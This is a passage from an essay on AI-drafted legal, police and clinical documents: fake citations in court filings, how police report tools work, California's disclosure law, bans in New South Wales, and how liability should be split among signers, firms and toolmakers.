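Aarons was describing other people's testimony, so he could have checked it without relying on memory. Searching the transcript for each witness's name would probably have exposed the invented witnesses in minutes. A computer-generated transcript is unlikely to leave out a whole witness, even if it contains other mistakes. If a model had instead added the white shirt to a bystander's affidavit, the bystander might have had no transcript to search and might have accepted the detail.

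### An expert's declaration about AI

A court relies on an expert witness's judgment but can look up the sources the expert cites. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, two plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration on AI and misinformation by Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford. Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration, which cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

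Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) explains how this happened. Hancock put "[cite]" in his prompts to mark where he would add sources later, but GPT-4o replaced these placeholders with invented sources, and he did not notice. In one of those places, he had meant to cite an article of his own.

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's expert declaration, which contained fake citations, and did not let the state replace it with a corrected one. In her January 10, 2025 decision, she accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not object to using AI for research. But Hancock had signed under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that his citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She noted that he normally checked citations with reference software for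 academic articles but had not done so here. She kept the state's other expert declaration, so the state still had some evidence on the subject.

A judge who is not an expert can't easily test an expert's opinion, and has to judge the expert's care partly from details that are easy to check. On that view, the fake citations were a reason to doubt the rest of the declaration too. The ruling may still seem harsh, since Hancock stood by every proposition and the plaintiffs seemed to accept that he was qualified. It came at an early stage, when the rules of evidence are looser, so Provinzino assessed Hancock's credibility without applying the full test for expert testimony.

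She suggested that a lawyer's reasonable inquiry may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output. Sometimes the lawyer introduced the errors. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a case in Washington state in which a lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare expert reports and that two AI tools had generated their inaccurate citations. The experts apparently did not verify them. The court excluded an expert's report because the citations made the opinions inherently unreliable.

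### How a recording becomes a police report

Police reports are usually less formal than affidavits, but they can matter more. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that a report is often the only official record of an incident, and that it influences pretrial detention decisions, plea bargains and trial strategy. Officers also reread their reports before testifying months or years later.

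The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* and EFF, a digital rights group, describe roughly this process:

1. The officer's camera records the encounter, and software turns the audio into text within minutes.
2. The officer logs in and enters some basic details about the incident.
3. A version of ChatGPT writes a narrative from the transcript. It does not use the video.
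4. The draft includes bracketed placeholders, which the officer can fill in or simply delete.
5. The officer corrects the text and submits it as their own report.

Anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned aloud is missing from the draft unless the officer adds it. The draft also depends on the quality of the audio. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that the transcription tool Whisper did well on routine traffic stops but less well in chaotic scenes, where it repeated phrases or missed key details. If other tools behave similarly, drafts will be worst for the incidents that courts most need to understand.

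Some errors are easy to spot. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) gives the police account of one in Heber City, Utah, where a body camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and the draft report described an officer turning into a frog. If a crime drama had been playing instead, the error could have been much more believable.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested three kinds of generative AI on police reports in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes one assault case from the tests. The input indicated that the victim had not gone to a medical facility but did not include a reason. The resulting report described the victim as having refused to go, which could make the injuries look less serious.

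The researchers also gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing false details, omissions and events in the wrong order, and asked the officers to correct them. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text, and presumably no memory of the incidents, so the exercise does not show how well an officer would check a report on an arrest they had made.

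Prosecutors have a more practical worry that defence lawyers can bring up an error whenever the officer who signed the report testifies, even if the error makes no difference to the case. In the same article, a memo from the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene.

The case for these tools is that they save time, but the evidence is mixed. Axon claims that Draft One halves report-writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, used the times when reports were started and filed to compare officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, who had Draft One with those who did not. Techdirt reports that he found no improvement in speed. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One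 for three months and decided not to keep it (Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*, 2025). Replaying the footage to check a draft could easily use up whatever time the draft saved, so a large saving might be a sign that officers are not checking much.

### What California requires

Until recently California did not restrict AI in police reports, and readers had no way of knowing whether a model had written one, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025) explains. The state's public defenders sponsored SB 524 to change that, and two sheriffs' offices opposed it. The law is now California's *Penal Code section 13663*. It places duties on both the officer and the agency:

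| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| The officer | Sign the report to verify that they reviewed its contents and that its facts "are true and correct" |
| The agency | Have a policy requiring that signature, the name of every AI program used and a prominent notice that AI wrote some or all of the report |
| The agency | Keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report |
| The agency | Keep an audit trail, for the same period, of who used the AI and which footage it drew on |

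The officer's promise is as strict as Florida's rule for citations, because it covers whether the facts are true, not just whether the officer believes them. But officers may be signing for facts they do not remember. Fortune (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant whose AI-drafted report included another officer's remark about the colour of the suspects' car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing. He considered the report completely accurate, and he may well have been right, because the microphone probably recorded more than he noticed. He could replay the recording and honestly confirm that his colleague made the remark, but not that he had heard it at the time.

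That difference can matter in court. If the sergeant had stopped a blue car, a judge might ask whether he knew at the time that the suspects were driving one. A report that mixes his memories with the transcript could make it look as though he did.

The retained draft lets a defence lawyer see what the model wrote and what the officer changed. Under California law, a draft is also not the officer's statement, which seems fair, because an officer should not have to answer for an error they corrected. The law covers only state and local agencies, so it would not apply to the federal immigration agent who used ChatGPT to write reports. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a judge's remark that the agent's use of ChatGPT "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

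### Whether a draft changes the signer's memory

Only one experiment seems to have directly tested whether errors in an AI-generated report affect memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details, then took memory tests. The false details significantly impaired their memory and changed how they perceived the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

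The researchers also tried two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage of the incident. Their paper describes both as largely effective, but their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial.

The study is weak evidence about people who sign their own accounts, because its participants had only read about the incident. An officer who was there may have a stronger memory, or a more confused one if the scene was frightening. The published abstract also contains no mention of a comparison with the same errors in a human-written report, so we can't tell from the study whether AI text is especially persuasive.

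Older research suggests that the effect does not depend on AI. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) describes two experiments in which people watched body-camera footage, read an officer's report containing misleading information, or did both. According to Discover Magazine, false reports could lead people to remember things that the footage did not show. AI seems to make this possible more often, because every officer who uses a drafting tool reads a finished account of the incident before writing their own.

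A simple precaution is for signers to record what they remember before reading the draft. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* recommends a similar two-step process, which it calls clean reporting, for body-camera footage, because watching a video can also change memories. Checking a draft against footage may therefore make the report more accurate about the event but less reliable as a record of what the officer noticed. If officers dictate a short account before seeing either the draft or the footage, the agency can keep evidence of both the event and what they noticed.

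### AI-drafted clinical notes

Doctors and dentists increasingly use similar tools, often called AI scribes. A microphone records the consultation, speech recognition produces a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, which then goes into the patient's record. The next clinician may prescribe a drug based on the note, even though it is not usually a sworn statement.

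A clinician who approves the note attests that it accurately records what the patient said, what the examination found and what the clinician concluded. The audio reliably captures only what the patient said. If a dentist feels a loose tooth and doesn't mention it, the model has no information about it. The note may also contain a diagnosis the clinician never made, in words they might have used.

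*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of these tools and related ones. It reports hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in notes, 44% of them serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At those rates, 100 draft notes of 40 sentences each would contain about 59 sentences with hallucinations, 26 of them serious. The tools also left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. These figures are uncertain because most of the evidence comes from simulations and single clinics, and the review includes nothing published after 2025.

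Notes written by hand have gaps too. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which staff had not documented about half of the patient problems they discussed aloud. In direct comparisons, AI left out less than clinicians did but invented more. When a clinician writes a note by hand, readers can infer that the clinician noticed each detail and thought it worth writing down. They can't infer this from a signed AI-drafted note, because it may include details the clinician never noticed.

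With a recording, the clinician could check the draft against what people said, but might still miss errors. Some products delete the recording automatically, which O'Kane and colleagues prefer where appropriate. Deleting it protects the patient's privacy but removes the best evidence if someone later disputes the note.

### Three ways to regulate sworn evidence

New South Wales, Australia, **forbids generated content** in affidavits and witness statements, and forbids using generative AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. The affidavit must also disclose that nobody used it in these ways. These rules come from the state Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23, which took effect in February 2025 and which other courts in the state have adopted. The text appears in the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024). Experts need the court's permission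 before using generative AI to draft a report, but transcription, translation and spelling correction are allowed. *‘Not a substitute’: Chief Justice responds to criticisms of GenAI ban* (Neilson, 2024) reports that lawyers who break the rule risk contempt of court, and that the court may reject the evidence.

The best reason for a ban is that if a witness absorbs a false detail from a draft, there may be no way to recover what they remembered before. Exact wording can also be evidence. A witness who says "I think he had something in his hand" is less certain than one who says "he was holding an object", and a model asked to tidy the first sentence could easily produce the second.

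The ban still allows "merely preparatory" work and lets lawyers use AI to prepare chronologies, so a witness who reads an inaccurate AI-generated chronology before giving their account could absorb its errors without anyone breaking the rule. Nor does the ban stop lawyers from rephrasing evidence themselves. Chief Justice Andrew Bell invited comments on the ban in November 2025 (Bell (2025), in *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*), and UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) lists it as under review.

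In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposes a similar but narrower rule. The council, which advises on the civil courts, would require lawyers who prepare witness statements for trial to declare that AI did not generate or rephrase the evidence. Experts could use AI but would have to explain how they used it.

California's approach for police reports is to **allow AI with disclosure and a retained first draft**. The best argument for this is that it preserves evidence of who wrote what. In 2025 EFF reported that Draft One erased the first draft when the officer exported the report. An officer whose testimony contradicted the report could then blame the AI, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. If the draft is kept, a lawyer can quickly check that claim. But the draft does not record what the officer remembered before reading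 it, so California's rule would work better if officers also had to give their own account first.

**Relying on the ordinary oath** has the advantage that the oath covers every cause of a false statement, including a lawyer who puts words in a witness's mouth, and nobody has to define AI. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) reports that the council's working group sees many of the risks as familiar ones that statements of truth and cross-examination already partly address. *Kohls* partly supports this, because Provinzino excluded the declaration without needing a special rule on AI.

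However, Hancock's errors were in citations that his opponents could look up. An oath protects much less against false memories. A witness who has come to remember a false detail from the model's draft believes it, so swearing to it is not perjury, and they may repeat it just as sincerely under cross-examination. Many defendants also plead guilty before anyone cross-examines the officer who signed the report.

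The best policy probably depends on whether there is an independent record. For eyewitness affidavits, a ban seems reasonable even on limited evidence, because a lawyer can write down what the witness says with little extra work. Police reports and clinical notes are more numerous and are often backed by a recording, so disclosure and retained drafts make more sense for them, provided someone also keeps the recording. For experts, a ban would give up useful tools for little gain. Hancock knew his subject and could have caught all three bad citations by looking them up.

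## Dividing responsibility among signers, firms and toolmakers

A false sentence can get past many people before anyone files it. For example, a junior lawyer prompts the model, a partner edits the draft, a second firm adds a section, and a local lawyer signs. Each of them could have caught the error, and each may have assumed that someone else would. Legal scholars have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s, mostly in securities law. They use the term "gatekeeper" for a third party who can stop misconduct by withholding cooperation or approval. Underwriters, auditors and lawyers are the usual examples.

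### When to make a gatekeeper pay

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who did not commit the misconduct, and did not benefit most from it, but could have prevented it. His answer comes down to four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and punishing the wrongdoer does not deter it enough.
2. Reputation and other private incentives do not already make the gatekeeper careful enough.
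3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A company's first sale of shares fits these conditions fairly well. Managers of a company that is running out of money may not fear a judgment three years away, and they need a bank to sell the shares. If every respectable bank insists on seeing the customer contracts, the managers cannot easily avoid showing them.

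The first condition applies differently to AI drafting. Kraakman was writing about wrongdoers, who hide the evidence, but most of a model's errors are accidents that the company would also like to fix. The company is already strictly liable for its registration statement, so it has good reason to check the draft itself. Adding gatekeeper liability matters most when the company might be unable to pay damages, or when its managers would rather not know about errors.

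The third condition fails for people who represent themselves in court, because they have no lawyer who could refuse to file. They account for most of the US entries in Charlotin's database. For litigants with lawyers, the condition holds better in court than on Wall Street. A litigant can replace a strict lawyer with a careless one, but whoever files the brief still has to sign it and can be punished for it.

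Whether the fourth condition is met depends on the kind of error. Opening a cited case takes a few minutes, so it is reasonable to expect every signing lawyer to do it. Finding a covenant the draft omits may mean reading hundreds of pages of contracts, and the company's own staff can usually do that more cheaply than an outsider.

### Whether reputation is enough

The second condition has caused the most disagreement. Laby's *Differentiating Gatekeepers* summarises the traditional account, in which a gatekeeper stops misconduct because the liability or loss of reputation it would otherwise expect outweighs its fee. Investors know this, so they trust what it certifies. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, describes gatekeepers as lending their reputations to companies that have none. An audit firm with thousands of clients should not risk its name to please one of them. Coffee thought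 reputation was the main check on gatekeepers, but that it had failed in the years before Enron's collapse, when auditors faced less risk of being sued and earned more from selling other services to the companies they audited.

In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers* (2001), Partnoy thought that scholars had too easily accepted the argument that concern for reputation keeps banks honest. If that concern is too weak to keep a company honest, he asked, why should it be strong enough for the company's bank? One answer is that a company goes public once, while a bank sells shares every month and will need the same investors again. That seems right for the bank, but less so for an individual banker, who may have collected a bonus and left before anyone finds the error.

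Reputation also works only if outsiders can tell who was careful. A prospectus that a bank checked line by line against the company's records looks the same as one it skimmed. Shapira (2024), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, argues that courts should let shareholders investigate possible misconduct by inspecting company documents about gatekeepers' work. For an AI-drafted prospectus, such documents might show whether anyone compared the draft with the contracts.

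### Evidence from 3,805 public offerings

The best recent data on how often gatekeepers pay come from *IPO Gatekeeper Liability*, a preliminary paper by Emily Strauss from January 2025. It covers 3,805 US initial public offerings from 1997 to 2019 and 261 Securities Act lawsuits over such offerings, filed between 2000 and 2019.

| | Underwriters | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits that named them | 205 | 16 |
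| Settlements with an identified payment from them | 7 | 9 |
| Median payment | $3.5 million | $5.5 million |

Investors rarely sued auditors, even when there were signs of trouble. Sixteen companies corrected their accounts for fraud-related reasons within three years of going public, but only one of their auditors faced a Securities Act claim. In another 950 offerings, the US audit regulator punished the company's auditor for misconduct within the next five years, but only three of those offerings led to a suit naming the auditor. This second group is weaker evidence because 795 of the 950 offerings involved the largest audit firms, where bad work on one audit is little indication of bad work on another.

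Underwriters seldom pay, partly because the companies promise to cover their losses. Nearly every underwriting agreement includes this promise, called indemnification. Federal appeals courts covering much of the country refuse to enforce these promises for securities claims, reasoning that they defeat the purpose of making underwriters liable. Companies generally honour them anyway, according to the lawyers Strauss consulted. The SEC does not let auditors accept such promises.

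Yet most of the offerings seemed sound, as only 85 of the companies (2.2%) filed for bankruptcy within three years. Strauss says this could mean either that reputation and professional habits keep gatekeepers careful without much help from the law, or that gatekeeper liability has failed and the market needs tighter rules. In a revised abstract that July, Strauss (2025) leaned towards the first explanation, calling gatekeeper liability "largely theoretical" and suggesting that reputation and lawyers' norms help sustain careful work.

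Lawyers' norms may themselves be a product of liability. Strauss surveyed lawyers who work on share offerings, and 89% of those who answered ranked establishing a due diligence defence among the top two reasons why underwriters investigate, while 67% ranked reputation with investors that highly. About ten lawyers responded, so the gap is probably only two people, but their answers give little reason to think that Section 11 has no effect. Few payments under Section 11 could also mean that it deters carelessness.

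Her sample also leaves out some of the biggest payments, such as the Citigroup defendants' settlement over WorldCom, which concerned bonds from a company that was already public. *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions*, by James Park, describes research finding that auditors continued to pay significant amounts in securities cases generally. Even in Strauss's data, auditors made an identified payment in nine of the sixteen suits that named them, so suits against auditors seem to be rare but serious.

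Reputation may not protect investors as well when models write the drafts. Every offering in the sample dates from before 2020, when people still had to read the source documents to write a prospectus. Bankruptcy and fraud are also poor measures of the errors that models make, since a company can misstate its largest customer's share of revenue and survive for decades. Strauss herself warns that the habit of careful investigation may be generational and could fade if lawyers stop believing in the threat of liability.

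### Strict liability with a limit

Some scholars would make gatekeepers pay for errors however carefully they checked, but would cap the amount. Coffee would make gatekeepers liable as insurers, up to a multiple of the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client. Partnoy would let each gatekeeper agree in advance to pay a stated percentage of whatever the company pays, subject to a legal minimum such as the gatekeeper's fee or between 1% and 5% of the company's payment.

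The earlier example of the miscounted customer shows how much these proposals differ. The company raised $200 million and owed investors $60 million. Suppose a single bank underwrote the whole offering for a fee of $14 million, and the company can pay.

| Rule | Can the bank avoid paying by proving it was careful? | Most the bank could owe |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11 today | Yes | $60 million |
| Coffee's cap, set at twice the fee for illustration | No | $28 million |
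| Partnoy's percentage, agreed at 10% | No | $6 million |
| Partnoy's percentage, with the fee as a minimum | No | $14 million |

Coffee proposed his cap mainly for auditors, so applying it to an underwriter is a stretch. Both proposals would save the cost of arguing in court about whether an investigation was reasonable. They would also discourage work that creates a good record without finding any errors, which Partnoy saw as a major waste under the present rules. This second advantage has probably grown, because a model can now write a convincing memorandum about an investigation in seconds, and a bank that pays for every error has no use for the memorandum unless somebody has actually investigated.

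One drawback is that a careful bank gets no credit when an error slips through. Another is that Partnoy would set the gatekeeper's share as a percentage of the cash the company actually pays. Read literally, his proposal would have the gatekeeper owe least when the company is bankrupt and investors most need another source of money.

Assaf Hamdani (2003) focused on how liability affects the price of gatekeeping. A bank might have 100 clients, five of which will make a serious error that costs the bank $6 million each. If it cannot tell which five, it must charge every client an extra $300,000 to recover the $30 million. Some careful clients will find this too expensive and raise money another way. If 50 of them leave, the other 50 must pay $600,000 each, which may drive more away. Cunningham, in *Beyond Liability*, adds that the threat of liability can make gatekeepers unwilling to look for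 fraud at all, and proposes rewarding those who do it well.

Hamdani's problem is less serious when the gatekeeper can tell clients apart. A bank could charge less to a company whose draft links every figure to a source document, because that draft costs less to check and probably contains fewer errors. That would give companies a reason to buy better drafting tools and use them properly. Hamdani still favoured strict liability for auditors, as did Coffee and Partnoy.

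### When several people could have caught it

Much of this theory assumed a single gatekeeper, or several who could each prevent misconduct alone. Tuch, in *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010), pointed out that real transactions involve several gatekeepers who depend on one another. The auditor examines the accounts, the lawyers examine the contracts, and the bank questions management. They can all miss an error that is outside each one's job. Tuch compares them to people who jointly cause an accident, and suggests reforms that would compel them to cooperate. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, he adds that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and that they rely for their fees on the clients they monitor.

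Sharing responsibility can weaken everyone's reason to check. Suppose that checking a brief costs $2,000 and removes a 5% chance of a $60,000 penalty. The check saves an expected $3,000, so a firm that is solely responsible should do it. But if two firms expect to split any penalty equally, the check saves each of them only $1,500, and neither has a financial reason to do it alone. They could solve this by splitting the cost of the check, but only if they discuss it. A court could solve it by making each firm liable for the whole penalty unless it made sure that someone had checked.

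To divide the work sensibly, it helps to know who can find an error cheaply, who gains from skipping the check and who can pay for the damage. For AI-drafted documents, the answers look roughly like this:

| Person or firm | What they can check most cheaply | What they gain by skipping it | Whether they can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever prompts the model | Which sources the model received, and which passages it wrote | Time | Rarely |
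| Signing lawyer | Citations, quotations and the court record | Hours they may not be able to bill | Modest sums |
| Supervising partner | Whether anyone did the checking, and what the draft omits | A larger profit on the case | Usually |
| Co-counsel at another firm | Their own section, and anything they are about to file | A fee for little work | Usually |
| Law firm | Training, deadlines, and access to databases | Higher profits across many cases | Usually |
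| Underwriter | The company's claims against outside evidence | A faster deal and a happier client | Yes |
| Model developer | Faults that recur for many users | Lower development costs and earlier sales | The largest can |

How much a lawyer gains by not checking a model's citations depends on how the client pays. A lawyer who bills by the hour is paid for checking, at least until the client objects, while one who charges a fixed fee keeps whatever time the model saves. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, argues that courts should reconsider their penalties partly because lawyers have financial incentives to skip the inquiry that Rule 11 requires.

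Nobody in the table is best placed to catch every error. The signing lawyer can easily discover that a quotation is false but may not know that the firm's tool invents quotations more often in bankruptcy cases than elsewhere. The developer might know that but cannot see which draft ends up in court. It therefore makes sense to assign each kind of error to the person who can find it most easily, and to make somebody senior responsible for confirming that the checks were done.

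The person who prompts the model has a duty to tell the others that a model wrote the text, which nobody else can do as easily. Without that warning, a partner may review the draft as lightly as they would normally review a trusted colleague's work.

### How courts have split the blame

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a judge could punish the individual signer under Rule 11 but not the law firm, because the rule was meant to impress on signers that the duty was personally theirs. Since a 1993 amendment, judges can punish any lawyer, firm or party responsible for a violation, and a firm must share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Under the amended rule, Judge Castel made the two lawyers in *Mata* and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty.

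The amendment was an improvement. The signer decides whether to open the cases, but the firm decides how many briefs the signer must finish in a week and whether they have access to a legal database. If only the signer pays, the firm has little financial reason to change either.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the 2025 insurance case mentioned earlier, a lawyer at Ellis George prepared an AI-generated outline and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates without telling them that AI had generated it. Nobody at either firm checked the outline before it went into the brief. According to Rodriguez, the court identified nine false, inaccurate or misleading citations and quotations.

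Michael Wilner, the retired judge the court had appointed to oversee this part of the case, blamed both firms. He thought passing on the outline without disclosing its origin had exposed the other lawyers to risk. But he also criticised those lawyers for failing to check the research, even after he had questioned parts of it. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 between them, rejected their briefs and denied the request the briefs supported. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he found their admissions sincere.

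This seems a good way to divide the blame. Either firm could have prevented the problem, the first with one sentence in an email and the second by opening the cases. Excusing the second firm because it did not know about the AI would reward lawyers for not asking. Making the firms pay jointly also avoids a long dispute about percentages, although they must still decide between themselves how much each pays.

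On June 23, 2026, a New York appellate court instead set separate fines for a lawyer and his firm in an appeal over a trip-and-fall accident. It fined the lawyer $8,000 for a brief with fake citations and quotations and the firm $2,500, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). The lawyer eventually admitted that AI had probably produced them. The court placed about three-quarters of the total on the individual and still gave the firm a reason to supervise. However, setting separate fines doesn't prevent the firm from paying the lawyer's share or leaving him to pay both.

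The Delaware ruling of November 2026 concerned local counsel, the Delaware bar members with whom lawyers from other states must work when they appear in Delaware's federal court. Local counsel often file papers that someone else has written. The $3,000 sanctions that Law360 reports fell on the other two lawyers, not on the local one, who had received the brief late.

Finding a breach without fining the local lawyer separates the question of whether the lawyer broke the rule from the question of what penalty is fair. Receiving a draft late limits what a lawyer can do, which is a fair reason for a lighter penalty, but it does not change what the lawyer certifies to the court by signing. If late delivery also excused the breach, firms could protect their local counsel by always sending the draft an hour before the deadline.

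Supervising partners can be responsible even if they never see the filing. Under the model professional rules that most states follow in some form, partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. A partner is also responsible for a colleague's violation if the partner ordered it, approved it knowing the facts, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. For example, a partner who learns of a fake citation before a hearing cannot leave the problem to the junior lawyer who signed the filing.

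### Whether toolmakers should pay

The companies that make the models have so far borne little of this responsibility. Section 11 does not list them among the people investors can sue, and Rule 11 applies to those who present papers to a court. An injured person would need to rely on ordinary contract, negligence or misleading-advertising law. No US court appears to have made a toolmaker pay for an error in a court filing or prospectus.

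One argument for holding developers liable is that they may be able to prevent errors for less money than signers can. Suppose a developer spent $2 million making its tool look up every citation in a database before showing it to the user. If customers used the tool for a million briefs, the check would cost $2 a brief. A lawyer who spends ten minutes on the same check at $300 an hour costs the client $50. The developer also learns from thousands of users where its tool goes wrong, while each signer sees only a few drafts. Developers can also usually pay more in damages than a lawyer in a small practice.

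Toolmakers also profit from the trust that leads people to skip checks. Rodriguez cites a 2023 press release in which LexisNexis advertised an AI product with "hallucination-free linked legal citations". That wording might mean only that each link opens a real case, but a busy lawyer could easily take it to mean that the case supports the sentence beside it. A real case can still be misdescribed, as real decisions were in Steven Howe's CoCounsel briefs.

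However, the developer does not see the final document. The signer may have altered the quotation, ignored a warning or asked for a draft without supplying the contracts. In the miscounted-customer example, the developer could not have known that three subsidiaries belonged to the same group, while the company's finance chief could have found out in an afternoon. Hamdani's point about prices also applies here. If developers had to pay for every uncaught error, they would charge careful and careless users alike, so careful users would subsidise careless ones. Signers who expected the developer to cover their losses might also check less.

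US negligence law also often bars people from recovering purely financial losses from a company they have no contract with. A person who sues over false information usually has to show that relying on it was justified, which is hard for a lawyer who had a duty to check it and had seen a warning to do so.

Users who have a contract with the toolmaker have usually agreed to disclaimers. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 told users to evaluate the accuracy of output before relying on it, and limited the company's liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. A lawyer who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, even if an invented case led to a $10,000 fine. In most states, by contrast, lawyers cannot ask their own clients to give up future malpractice claims unless an independent lawyer advises the client on that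 agreement.

A disclaimer of reliability seems fair for a general-purpose chatbot that nobody sold as a legal database. It is harder to defend when a company tells lawyers in its advertising that a product's citations are reliable, charges them extra for it and then disclaims that reliability in its terms.

Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and its answer included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and published nothing. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because a reasonable reader who had seen its warnings would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had also suffered no loss. The decision therefore gives little guidance for cases where the user believed the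 output and someone lost money.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's suit against OpenAI, filed in March 2026, bears more directly on court filings. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT in effect practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, which left the insurer paying lawyers to answer her filings. Because the insurer never agreed to OpenAI's terms as a user, the disclaimers that limit users' claims may protect OpenAI less here. The case also shows why people seek money from toolmakers, since someone who represents herself can seldom repay a company's legal fees. But the woman decided what to file, and a court may well hold that her decisions, rather than the software, caused the expense.

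Making toolmakers liable for some errors seems more sensible than making them liable for all or none. They should pay when their product fails to do what they specifically advertised, or when they know of a recurring fault and do not tell users, because signers cannot easily discover these problems themselves. The company and the people who sign should remain responsible for whether a particular contract says what the prospectus claims. Any payment from the toolmaker should not replace the signer's duty to the court or investors, because a reader of the document cannot enforce a promise between a law firm and its software supplier.

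### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, has a more basic objection to placing responsibility on the human at the end of an automated process. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that human operators can take the blame for events they had only limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. She compares these operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

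One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they made serious mistakes. But Elish argues that automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, so human error explains only part of the crash.

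People who sign AI-drafted documents could end up in a similar position. A firm that used to expect five briefs a week from a junior lawyer might now assign thirty AI-drafted ones and require the lawyer to certify each. Its records would show that a human had verified every brief. The firm would keep the savings, while the lawyer would be penalized for any false quotation that went unnoticed.

One reply is that a signer can always refuse to sign. Unlike the Air France pilots, who had a few minutes and could not hand the plane to someone else, a lawyer can open the cited cases, remove a doubtful sentence, ask for more time or decline to file. The power to refuse is what makes someone a gatekeeper, and Section 11 protects a director who resigns and reports the problem before the offering takes effect. This reply is convincing for LoDuca and Hersh, because nobody stopped them from reading the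 cases and both had chances to correct the record after somebody pointed out the errors.

The case for holding signers responsible is less convincing when refusing to sign would have serious consequences for them. A partner can turn down a client, but a first-year lawyer who declines to sign may lose their job, and a police officer cannot simply leave an arrest unreported. They may also lack the knowledge they need if their employer has not told them which passages a model wrote or given them access to source documents such as contracts. They can still decide whether to sign, but they have little control over whether they can check what they are certifying.

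Removing the signer's responsibility would be wrong, because readers would lose the one person who has promised to check. Elish's argument better supports making the organisation share the penalty whenever it set the workload, chose the tool or withheld the sources. Rule 11 already allows this for law firms. A judge deciding how to divide a sanction could ask how many documents the signer had to certify that week, how long the firm allowed for each, and how it treated the last person who asked for more time.

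## Deciding how much to check

Someone who signs a document certifies all of it, so they need to know the chance that it contains any error. That chance can be high even when the AI is usually right. Suppose each of the 40 citations in a brief has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, which is between the 1.2% and 6.6% that Liu and colleagues measured for two versions of ChatGPT. The chance of at least one wrong citation is then 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

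If a reviewer finds a third of the errors, each citation still has a 1.33% chance of being wrong. The table gives the chance that at least one error goes undetected in this brief, and in a prospectus with 3,000 checkable statements that each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

| Detection rate | Brief | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 55% | 95% |
| One third | 42% | 86% |
| 95% | 4% | 14% |

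Finding a third of the errors is useful, but the chance that the brief still contains one is only a little below 50%. The prospectus draft is twenty times more accurate per statement, but it is so long that it contains three errors on average. A reviewer would have to find about 98% of them to reduce the chance of missing any to 5%. Some of the errors would be immaterial, though, and the company would owe nothing for those.

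### When errors cluster

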